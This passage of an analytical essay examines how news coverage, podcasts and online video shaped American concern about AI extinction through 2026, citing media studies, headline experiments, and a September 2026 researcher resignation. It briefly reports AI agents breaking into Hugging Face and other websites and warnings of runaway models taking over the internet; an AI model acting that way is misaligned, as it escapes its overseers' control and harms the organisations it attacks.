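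YouGov's polls don't fill the gap, because the last one in the table ended in early April. It shows only that extinction concern had not passed its 2023 level before the incidents. Two large enough surveys, one in early July and one in August, would have been a much better test. With 300 people in each, awareness would have had to rise by about 7 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise, while with 3,000 a little over 2 points would have been enough.

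## What news coverage does to people's sense of the risk

The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that heavy media attention helped make more Americans aware of AI extinction in 2026. For that to be true, the news must mention extinction fairly often, and people must think differently after reading about it. Researchers have studied both, though mostly before 2026.

### How coverage can change opinion

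News coverage affects which issues people think are important, an effect called *agenda setting*. If AI is in the headlines every day, readers may conclude that it matters even if they forget the articles. The way journalists present an issue also affects how people judge it, which is called *framing*. A newspaper could accurately describe the Hugging Face break-in as either a badly isolated test or an escape by AI agents. The first suggests that better security would solve the problem, while the second suggests that it might not.

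These effects should show up in different polls. Agenda setting brings an issue to mind, so it should mostly raise unprompted awareness and salience. Framing should do more to change how likely or how frightening people think extinction is. In polls since April 2023, awareness rose while concern about extinction ended up about where it began, which is the pattern agenda setting would produce. But anything else that made people think about AI more often, such as using it at work, could have produced the same pattern.

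People rely on the news most for dangers they can't observe. Drivers see accidents and near misses, so they have some idea of the danger without reading about it, but nobody has seen AI cause an extinction. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* that a risk is hard to calculate when its probability and consequences are so uncertain. Psychologists therefore often study how threatening a danger seems. For AI extinction, that impression usually comes from an article, a film or another person.

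Heavy coverage doesn't necessarily frighten people. Brauner and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which people who used more media saw more advantages in AI, perhaps because the government controls the media there. People to whom AI mattered most personally were also less influenced by the media.

### How much AI news is about extinction

For decades, news about AI was mostly favourable. In 2017, Fast and Horvitz analysed thirty years of New York Times articles and found more optimism than pessimism, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in later years. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

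*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) scored headlines in European and American newspapers for anxiety, based on how far they presented AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. After ChatGPT's release, newspapers wrote more about AI and their headlines were more negative, especially in the regional press.

A headline can be anxious without being about extinction, however. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the subjects directly. They collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and were able to read 42,853 of them, from 27 countries. They then used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to list the harms in each article and sort them into categories. It found harms in 16,312 articles, many of which mentioned more than one:

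| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of the AI articles in the sample, mentioned existential risk. Some of these weren't about the doom narrative, because the category also covers wars that AI might start.

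The figures are approximate. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15 percent of them in a clearly wrong category. It found at least 70 percent of the existential risks. If it missed 30 percent across the whole sample and never counted another harm as existential by mistake, the true share would be about 10 percent. The sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls.

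A small share of articles can still reach many people. The researchers had links to 163,314 articles from 277 outlets but could open only about a quarter of them. If the rest were similar, outlets published an average of about 16 articles each mentioning existential risk in 34 months, or roughly one every two months. A regular reader would have come across the idea several times, and extinction is easier to remember than most news. That may be enough to start an availability cascade. But the same reader would have seen three or four times as many articles about economic harm, so the count is evidence against the idea that newspapers constantly told people about extinction.

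More recent studies do not suggest that predictions of doom came to dominate coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading US dailies and found that their AI coverage was cautious in tone and dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with speculative futures. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47 percent of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive and 32 percent as neutral, though business articles are unlikely to contain warnings of extinction. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a study of 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 by the media-measurement firm Carma, describes a shift from presenting AI as a productivity tool to presenting it as strategic infrastructure.

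News coverage can also bring up extinction by comparing AI to other threats. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that all three newspapers studied often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The Center for AI Safety's statement had made the nuclear comparison too, so journalists may have taken it from the people they were reporting on.

All these studies cover periods before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The share of articles about existential risk has probably risen since then.

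### Whose voices readers hear

Journalists give a few company leaders most of their coverage of people in AI. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* analyzes 12,000 articles from 2025 in 37 countries and other markets. Sam Altman had 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27 percent and Jensen Huang 13 percent. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic stresses safety, had 4 percent. These figures measure prominence, so they don't show how often each man was warning about AI or promoting it.

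Quoting companies seems to make coverage more positive. *Disappointment or hype?* found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. This supports Philip Ball's complaint that journalists too readily believe industry figures who promise wonders. It is also some evidence against the idea that AI news is frightening because of what the industry says, although a few memorable warnings could outweigh many cheerful product stories.

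The harms that readers hear about depend on where they live. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in about 9 percent of the articles on AI harms in Europe and the Middle East, compared with 6.7 percent in North America, and Africa had the lowest share. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared six countries using broader categories. Inequality, economic harm and environmental damage together appeared in 45 percent of South African articles and 25 percent of Israeli ones. Australian outlets wrote most about malicious use, which appeared in 39 percent of their articles, compared with 31 percent in the United States.

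Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning ones. When covering AI's failures, left-leaning outlets in the United States wrote about what AI couldn't do reliably, for example that ChatGPT lacks a moral compass and has guardrails that are easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about what it might become able to do, including "annihilat[ing] humankind". The American sample had only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets, so a few publications could account for much of this difference.

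In YouGov's polls, liberals became more worried than conservatives, the opposite of what would be expected if reading about extinction were the main cause of fear. However, the article counts stop in October 2024, and left-leaning outlets may have written more about extinction since. Right-leaning editors may also have been following their readers, since Republicans were more uneasy than Democrats at the time.

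### What five headlines do to a reader

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of headlines directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

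One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31 points, or about 3 percent of the range. This last increase wasn't statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. Without that correction, three or four of the 69 would look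 significant by chance at the usual threshold even if headlines had no effect.

Reading about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment showed no such difference. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

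These results are evidence against the common criticism that extinction warnings distract from present harms, at least for individual readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about public debate, where attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. The warnings might still affect funding or regulators' priorities, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers an open question. But people don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers, so they can worry more about extinction without worrying less about other risks.

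Some of the effect may have been a general impression that AI is powerful and dangerous. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, nearly two-thirds of the increase for existential harms. People also rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could give a higher rating because the headlines convinced them that AI could end humanity, without thinking it any more likely that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effects on existential risk that they report in the article all come from the capability question.

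### What an hour of argument does

A public talk gives people much more to think about than a few headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes at Harvard University discussing the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the possibility that language models understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

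Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and 89 people answered both times. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer. How people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

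| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The difference between newcomers and people who had heard a great deal is clearer, and the groups started with similar estimates.

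If news coverage works the same way, the first article someone reads about extinction matters much more than the twentieth. Coverage would then have had its largest effect around 2023, when the idea was new to most people. That might help explain why extinction concern was no higher in spring 2026 than in April 2023, despite three more years of news. But this is a lot to infer from nine newcomers who changed their answers at one event.

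The study had no control group, so it can't show how many people would have changed their answers anyway, or whether a talk by a sceptic would have moved them the other way. The audience was also unusual, since people chose to come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate beforehand was around 50 percent, compared with 15 percent in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of the American public.

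About 180 people attended, so half are missing from the results. Forty answered only the first survey, and if many of them were unconvinced, the average rise is too high. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. They also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when someone Soares had just persuaded might have remembered knowing less than they did. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk, so it would help if someone else repeated the study.

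### Believing a warning without acting on it

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) accepts that AI could cause human extinction but argues that warnings about it have done little to raise public interest. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

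One proposed explanation for why people discount warnings about AI extinction is human psychology. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes scenarios of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. And they pay more attention to risks they can connect with their own lives, such as a chatbot harming their child, than to an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

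A study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would get people to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk ranked last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six themes.

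This method can only rank messages against one another, so one of the six themes would have come last even if all six had alarmed people. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence about whether such headlines affect beliefs, because they compared people who had read about existential risk with people who had read nothing. The two results are compatible, since a warning can make people think the danger is somewhat greater without making them act on it. Similarly, most voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction do not rank it among their most important issues.

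The claim about public interest is more convincing for searches and political action than for awareness, since unprompted awareness more than tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Searches for "AI extinction" may be low because people have already read about it in the news.

Trippenbach and colleagues also consider an awkward case, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed public opinion about nuclear weapons although nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. They reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings should become more persuasive once a real event makes them easier to imagine. That would fit the Engagious dial tests, in which an account of the Hugging Face break-in persuaded conservatives after the executives' warnings had failed to. Stories and incidents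 would then work together, because an incident makes the warning believable and people learn from the warning what the incident might lead to.

### From an experiment to a country

The effect of five headlines must fade, shrink with repetition, or both, so multiplying it by the number of headlines people read would overstate their total effect. If every set of five raised the rating by 0.28 points permanently, one set a week would raise it by more than 14 points in a year, on a scale that spans only 4 points.

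Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how long their effect lasted, but suppose, for illustration, that half of it disappears each week. The effect of a single set of headlines would then be less than 0.02 points after four weeks. With a new set every week, the rating just after each set would level off at about 0.56 points above its starting level, and it would fall back if the coverage stopped. Extinction concern fell in 2024, after public talk of extinction had died down, which is consistent with fading effects.

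The experiment could also overstate or understate the effect. Its participants had to look at the headlines, whereas ordinary readers can scroll past them, so the effect outside the experiment may be smaller. But both groups had already lived through the coverage of 2023, so the experiment measured only the effect of five more headlines. The difference between years of coverage and none could be much larger.

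Even an exact figure for the effect of headlines would not show why editors printed them. Sanguinetti and Palomo found more negative headlines after the release of ChatGPT, which was a real change in what the public could use, so the headlines may have been a response to AI's progress. Allaham and colleagues' figure of 7.2 percent is an average over almost three years, so it can't show whether extinction coverage rose after new models and incidents or continued through quiet months.

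## What podcasts and online video add

The studies of newspapers leave out much of what people now watch and listen to. A news article might contain a few paragraphs on AI extinction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed it and related subjects with the podcaster Joe Rogan for 134 minutes on 3 July 2025, according to TheTVDB's episode listing *#2345* (2025). At 150 words a minute, that is about 20,000 words, or roughly a quarter of a book.

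### How a long interview differs from a news report

The Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* describes conversational podcasts as longer than daily news podcasts, led by personalities and often opinionated. They take less time and money to make than documentary series, which they have largely replaced in the United States.

Some listeners come to feel they know the host, a one-sided closeness that the Reuters Institute calls a parasocial attachment. The institute thinks video can deepen it by showing faces and body language. Its evidence comes from a panel of 50 regular podcast users in three countries, so it cannot show how common the feeling is. But if a host they trust in this way takes a warning seriously, listeners may take it more seriously than if they had read it in a newspaper.

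Reporters usually look for somebody to dispute a startling claim, but podcast hosts don't have to, and on a show with one guest there may be nobody else to object. Some shows do arrange disagreement. Liron Shapira, who gives AI doom a 50 percent chance, hosts the podcast Doom Debates, and one past guest, Matthew Adelstein, thinks the chance is low.

But most viewers see only part of a long video. One creator of AI safety videos reports that people watch an average of 12 percent of his most popular podcasts on YouTube. At that rate, a viewer would see 16 minutes of a conversation as long as Rogan's with Yampolskiy. People who listen while driving or walking may hear more.

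A short clip can reach far more people than the show it comes from. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira interviews two laid-off Hollywood producers whose podcast about AI has 30,000 followers across its accounts. Their clip about ChatGPT's tendency to bring up goblins had a million views, and another about a protest over AI at a film premiere had two million. Neither clip was about extinction. Clips also have little room for an argument or its caveats, so one about extinction probably affects people more like a headline than like a two-hour conversation.

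### What large shows have told their audiences

The best-documented case is *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a YouTube video from 9 July 2025. In it, Floyd told the story of the *AI 2027* forecast and warned about loss of control, a race between developers and extreme concentration of power. It was the first long video from AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, including on careers in reducing AI risk. In its launch announcement, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it was time for the broader public to join the conversation. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, this makes the organisation an availability entrepreneur, apparently with altruistic motives.

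80,000 Hours had expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by the end of 2025 and later passed 10 million. The channel's next video, about a real failure in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", passed 3 million. The video about an imagined future therefore drew about three times as many views, which fits the view that stories drive the fear. The comparison is weak, because the first video had been out three months longer and people shared it more. Viewers also watched more of the Grok video, 35 percent on average compared with 29 percent of the first.

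Commenters accused both videos of fear-mongering. Matt Reardon criticized the *AI 2027* video mainly for not making an argument. If he is right, the viewers it frightened were responding to a vivid scenario rather than to reasons for believing it.

Comparable figures for podcasts are harder to get, though the Reuters Institute says Rogan's audience is in the millions. According to a summary in Spoken Goods' *2345 Roman Yampolskiy* (2025), Yampolskiy told Rogan that superintelligence may be impossible to control and could cause human extinction, and that present safety methods cannot guarantee control. They also discussed whether reality is a simulation, according to Speak's *#2345*. That discussion may have made the warning sound more like entertainment.

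By 29 September 2026, Rogan was giving the warning himself. indy100's *Joe Rogan shares his fears over the future of AI* reports that he compared AI to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and told his guest, the comedian Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble." He added that AI was already breaking into websites and asked what would happen when it took over the power grid. Rogan used the films to describe the danger and recent incidents to argue that it was real, so his listeners would have trouble saying which had worried them.

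The same show has also featured the other side. *Joe Rogan on AI safety*, a forum post from 2025, describes an episode in which the investor Marc Andreessen celebrated Donald Trump's election because he opposed the Biden administration's approach to regulating AI. Andreessen is not an exact counterpart to Yampolskiy, since someone can oppose regulation without arguing that extinction is impossible. According to the post, Rogan was later appalled by a proposed ten-year ban on regulating AI. If so, hearing Andreessen's case had not turned him against regulation.

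A July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, shows how a podcast's description can overstate its guest's view. seemorerocks reposted the episode's description in *He Risked Everything To Warn You*. The description begins by saying Kokotajlo believes there is a 70 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction, but later says he puts the odds of "catastrophe" as high as 70 percent. A catastrophe need not kill everyone, and "as high as" suggests the top of a range, so someone who read only the opening would remember a more extreme claim.

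### Who listens, and whether they treat it as news

Many Americans listen to podcasts, but few people depend on them for news. In an August 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*, 54 percent of U.S. adults had listened to a podcast in the past year. About 32 percent got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22 percent in 2020, but only 6 percent preferred them to every other news source. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* found that 15 percent of Americans use a news podcast every week. Across the countries it covers, fewer than 2 percent of people call podcasts their main source of news.

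These figures may miss much of the audience for warnings about AI. Someone who plays a comedian's conversation with Rogan for fun may not count it as news, even if it is the only place they hear about AI extinction that month.

Podcast listeners have become less likely to trust what they hear. Axios' *Americans mostly believe news they hear on podcasts* (2023) reported an earlier Pew survey in which 87 percent of podcast news listeners expected the news they heard there to be mostly accurate. In that survey, 31 percent trusted podcast news more than news from other sources and 15 percent trusted it less. By August 2025, each group was 23 percent.

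Young adults use podcasts and online video for news much more than older people do. In Pew's 2025 survey, 39 percent of adults under 30 got news from podcasts at least sometimes, compared with 18 percent of those aged 65 and over. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that the share of under-30s who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 9 percent in 2020 to 39 percent. Among all adults, 34 percent regularly get news on YouTube, according to Pew Research Center's *Where Americans are getting their news in the digital age*. Online shows could therefore have contributed to the recent rise in general worry about AI among young adults, but so could their worries about jobs.

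Podcasts are a weaker explanation for why liberals became more worried about extinction while conservatives did not. Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to get news from podcasts, at 33 and 32 percent. Among those who do, 31 percent of Republicans trust that news more than other news, compared with 15 percent of Democrats. If both groups heard the same warnings, Republicans should have been easier to persuade. But the two groups may listen to different shows.

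### Watching is not the same as believing

Organisations that fund or make videos about AI risk know much more about how much people watch than about how it affects them. 80,000 Hours counted 1.4 million hours of viewing for its *AI 2027* video, or about nine minutes per view. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the video changes their behaviour.

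Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, try to compare channels by a single measure, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*f × *Q*m

*Q*ₐ is how influential the audience is, *Q*f is how well the video conveys its message, and *Q*m is how close that message is to the one the funder wants people to hear. A minute watched by an average person counts as 1 on the audience scale, while one watched by the US president alone might count as a billion. They estimate that good channels achieve 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar.

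The estimates are rough. One creator replied that they undercounted viewing of his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. Correcting both errors, he said, raised his result from 18 to 389 minutes watched per dollar. He also noted that some podcasts pay to promote their episodes, which inflates their view counts. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

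The formula's larger problem for explaining opinion polls is that it doesn't measure belief. A viewer who watches to the end and dismisses the argument adds more minutes than one who gets frightened and switches off. The weights also reflect a funder's priorities, while a poll counts the president the same as anyone else. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Chen and Abramovitch compared viewers' beliefs with those of similar people who hadn't watched, so their figures provide no causal evidence that the videos made anyone more afraid. The headline experiments come closer to providing that evidence, but a few headlines are much shorter than a podcast.

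### How far one episode could move a poll

Simple arithmetic can at least limit how much one episode could have done. Suppose a video gets 10 million views, half of them from different people, and 40 percent of those people are US adults. Suppose also that it persuades one in five of them to start worrying about extinction. There are about 270 million adults in the United States, so the effect on extinction concern is:

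10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 270,000,000 ≈ 0.0015

That is about 0.15 percentage points, far too little for any ordinary poll to detect. One in five is probably too high. Even at Nate Soares's Harvard event, where people had chosen to hear an hour of argument, only about a third raised their estimates.

A single episode couldn't produce a ten-point rise under any assumptions, because that would require persuading 27 million adults. Even if all 10 million views came from different American adults and every one of them was persuaded, the rise would be 3.7 points.

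Many episodes could have a larger effect, but only if they reach different people. Nearly 70 videos like the one in the example would produce a ten-point rise if each reached different viewers. If all 70 reached the same 2 million adults, the rise could not exceed about 0.7 points, however persuasive they were. Real audiences partly overlap, since YouTube is likely to recommend another video about AI doom to people who watch one.

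Viewers may also pass the fear on. If each newly worried person makes another 0.5 people worried on average, and each of those does the same, the total effect doubles to 0.3 points. If each makes another 0.9 people worried, it grows tenfold to 1.5 points. So conversations and clips matter a great deal if the fear spreads as an availability cascade, but very little if most viewers keep it to themselves.

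Unprompted awareness should be easier to raise than concern, because viewers only have to remember that AI is a possible cause of extinction. In the example, a single video could again add at most about 0.7 points, if all 2 million US viewers had never thought of AI as a possible cause before and all of them named it afterwards. The effect on the Existential Risk Observatory's results could be larger, because it recruits people who spend time online and may watch more of these videos than most Americans.

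Yampolskiy's appearance and the *AI 2027* video, both from July 2025, also came too late to explain most of the recovery in extinction concern, which YouGov had already recorded by the end of June. By the following April, after the video had drawn millions of views, concern was only 2 points higher, a change that could easily be chance.

### Worried people choose worried shows

A survey would probably find that people who watch videos about AI doom are more afraid of it than people who don't. This could happen even if the videos had no effect, because people who are already worried may be more likely to watch them. Suppose 40 percent of people are worried, and 20 percent of the worried watch such videos, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Then 57 percent of viewers would be worried, compared with 37 percent of non-viewers.

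Optimists also choose shows that match their views. In July 2026, the investing podcast Milk Road AI, whose host describes it as "99% optimistic about AI", invited Shapira to argue for doom. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, Shapira (2026) thanked the host for letting him into his "echo chamber", and the host agreed that it was one. Such invitations expose unworried listeners to warnings they did not seek out.

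People also come across a lot of news without choosing it. *More Americans getting news by chance rather than seeking it out* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49 percent of adults said they mostly get news this way, up from 39 percent in 2019. 80,000 Hours first promoted its *AI 2027* video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, who were presumably interested in the subject. The share of people who clicked on it rose as YouTube then showed it to others. But YouTube chooses these viewers partly by what they have watched before, so their exposure is not random.

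Guests and hosts both have reasons to be alarming. Speaking out can help a guest's career, and Big Technology notes that only two opinions now seem to get attention, that AI may well kill everyone and that the warnings are just marketing. Someone who thinks the danger is real but modest makes a less exciting guest.

Hosts can measure what attracts an audience. 80,000 Hours tested titles and thumbnails for its *AI 2027* video on YouTube viewers, and considers both the testing and the topic crucial to the video's success. The topic also did unusually well for the BBC World Service. 80,000 Hours doubts that lurid wording always helps, but this process can favour alarm even if everyone is sincere. If ten honest guests give ten different estimates and the most frightening interview gets the most views, hosts will invite more guests like that one, and high estimates will be more common in the interviews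 the public hears than among researchers.

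## The alarm of September 2026 as a test case

On the evening of 8 September 2026 in California, the 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Some accounts give the date as 9 September because it was past midnight further east. Better-known people had given warnings like his since 2023, but none had drawn such a large audience. The episode is therefore a rough test of what makes people listen to a warning. Because pollsters were interviewing Americans within days, it might also show whether listening made them more afraid.

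### From a resignation to a White House accord

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. Quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admit more fear in private than in public. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but felt compelled to race in case someone less careful got there first. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face break-in had made this more likely.

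Most of this was testimony about what insiders believe, so it mattered a great deal whether other insiders would confirm it, and several did. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

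Hubinger's estimate soon changed when repeated. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gives it as more than 10 percent "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. Coxon had used the nearer date, and the two claims were easy to merge.

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was preparing a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

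Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published an essay in favour of slowing down. According to *63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he argued that without new measures AI could outgrow people's ability to control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of runaway models might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. paddo's blog describes the essay as "a plan to keep building". Both descriptions can be true, because a company that slows down is still building.

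President Trump called the warnings a hoax. But on 29 September he met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal and external reviews of their work.

### Three resignations compared

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's audience with those of two other researchers who resigned over safety, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma:

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
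|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Company he left | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | about 1 million in 48 hours | over 100 million within days |
| The warning | Products had come before safety | The world was "in peril" | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Public opinion on data centres | Barely an issue | Turning against them | Firmly against them |
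| Hugging Face break-in | Not yet | Not yet | Two months earlier |

By 13 September, according to paddo, Coxon's thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's. X can count the same person more than once, so views are not a count of people, and a view may only mean that someone scrolled past. A summary published with Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) nevertheless said that 100 million people had seen the posts.

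The comparison can serve as a natural experiment, in which events happen to vary one cause while the others stay the same, only if the three men said the same thing. In that case, whatever made people listen to Coxon must have come from outside the message. Lichtenberg says the argument was not obviously different, and calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Both posts did complain that companies were neglecting safety, but Leike complained about "shiny products", whereas Coxon wrote about everyone dying by a particular date. Hinton had been giving odds of catastrophe since 2023, so the belief behind Coxon's post was old, but its wording was more frightening than Leike's and easier to repeat.

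Measured capability does not explain the size of each resignation's audience. If the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, as METR estimated, it doubled almost five times between Leike's resignation and Sharma's, and fewer than two times between Sharma's and Coxon's. Yet Sharma's audience was smaller than Leike's, and Coxon's was about a hundred times larger than Sharma's. A defender of the capability view could say that AI crossed an important threshold in July 2026, when agents broke into an outside company. Coxon cited that attack as a warning shot.

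However, opposition to data centres also hardened between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. Coxon's case differs from the earlier two in both the break-in and this stronger opposition, so the three cases can't show which mattered more.

A fourth case suggests that even the two together were not enough. In July 2026, after the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, all far more senior than Coxon. Although the public was already angry about data centres, Lichtenberg finds that the letter did not get the immediate response from both parties that Coxon's posts did. A request for tools to pace development is less memorable than a man who gives up his job and shares because he thinks everyone may die. News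 of further incidents also came out between July and September, so the public had more reason to worry by the time Coxon resigned.

Luck may account for much of the rest. Suppose 100,000 people see a post at first, and each view leads on average to *r* further views as people share it. The total is then 100,000 ÷ (1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.9, the post gets 1 million views, about as many as Sharma's. If *r* is 0.999, it gets 100 million. An 11 percent increase in people's readiness to share would multiply the post's views by 100. A post's timing or a few early shares from popular accounts could have much the same effect as a change in the public mood, so the gap in views does not mean that people were a hundred times more worried in September than in February.

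### The claim that somebody organised it

Some conservatives thought the post had spread too fast to be spontaneous. PJ Media (2026) reports the evidence collected by Parker Thayer, an investigative journalist, who called it the start of a sophisticated and well-funded public relations campaign for regulating AI:

- The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about the resignation, with quotes from Coxon, 18 minutes before his first post.
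- The first three people to quote the post on X did so within 15 minutes. All three work for groups that campaign on AI policy, and one was Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. PJ Media names them on the authority of the chatbot Grok.
- Thayer says that the same donor, the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, funds all three groups, and that a Moskovitz foundation gave Coxon a scholarship of $20,159 in 2022.
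- A programme officer at Coefficient Giving, another organisation Moskovitz funds, quoted the post after 27 minutes.
- Sanders already had a bill on superintelligence ready.

The first point is good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement with a newspaper, which is unsurprising for someone who resigned to warn the public. The three campaigners may also have known in advance, but people who work on AI policy have good reason to share such news quickly anyway. Thayer cites no message, payment or instruction connecting the donor to the post. Moskovitz says he is an investor in Anthropic, one of the two companies Coxon accused.

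Kokotajlo and other campaigners like him were also active in February, when Sharma's post got about 1 million views. Their campaigning can explain the difference only if they did something new in September. Kuran and Sunstein's account of availability cascades allows for such campaigners, who can start a cascade but can't make millions of strangers continue it. PJ Media goes well beyond Thayer's evidence when it suggests that Marxists, Islamists, Russia or the Chinese Communist Party might be behind such panics.

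### What pollsters found afterwards

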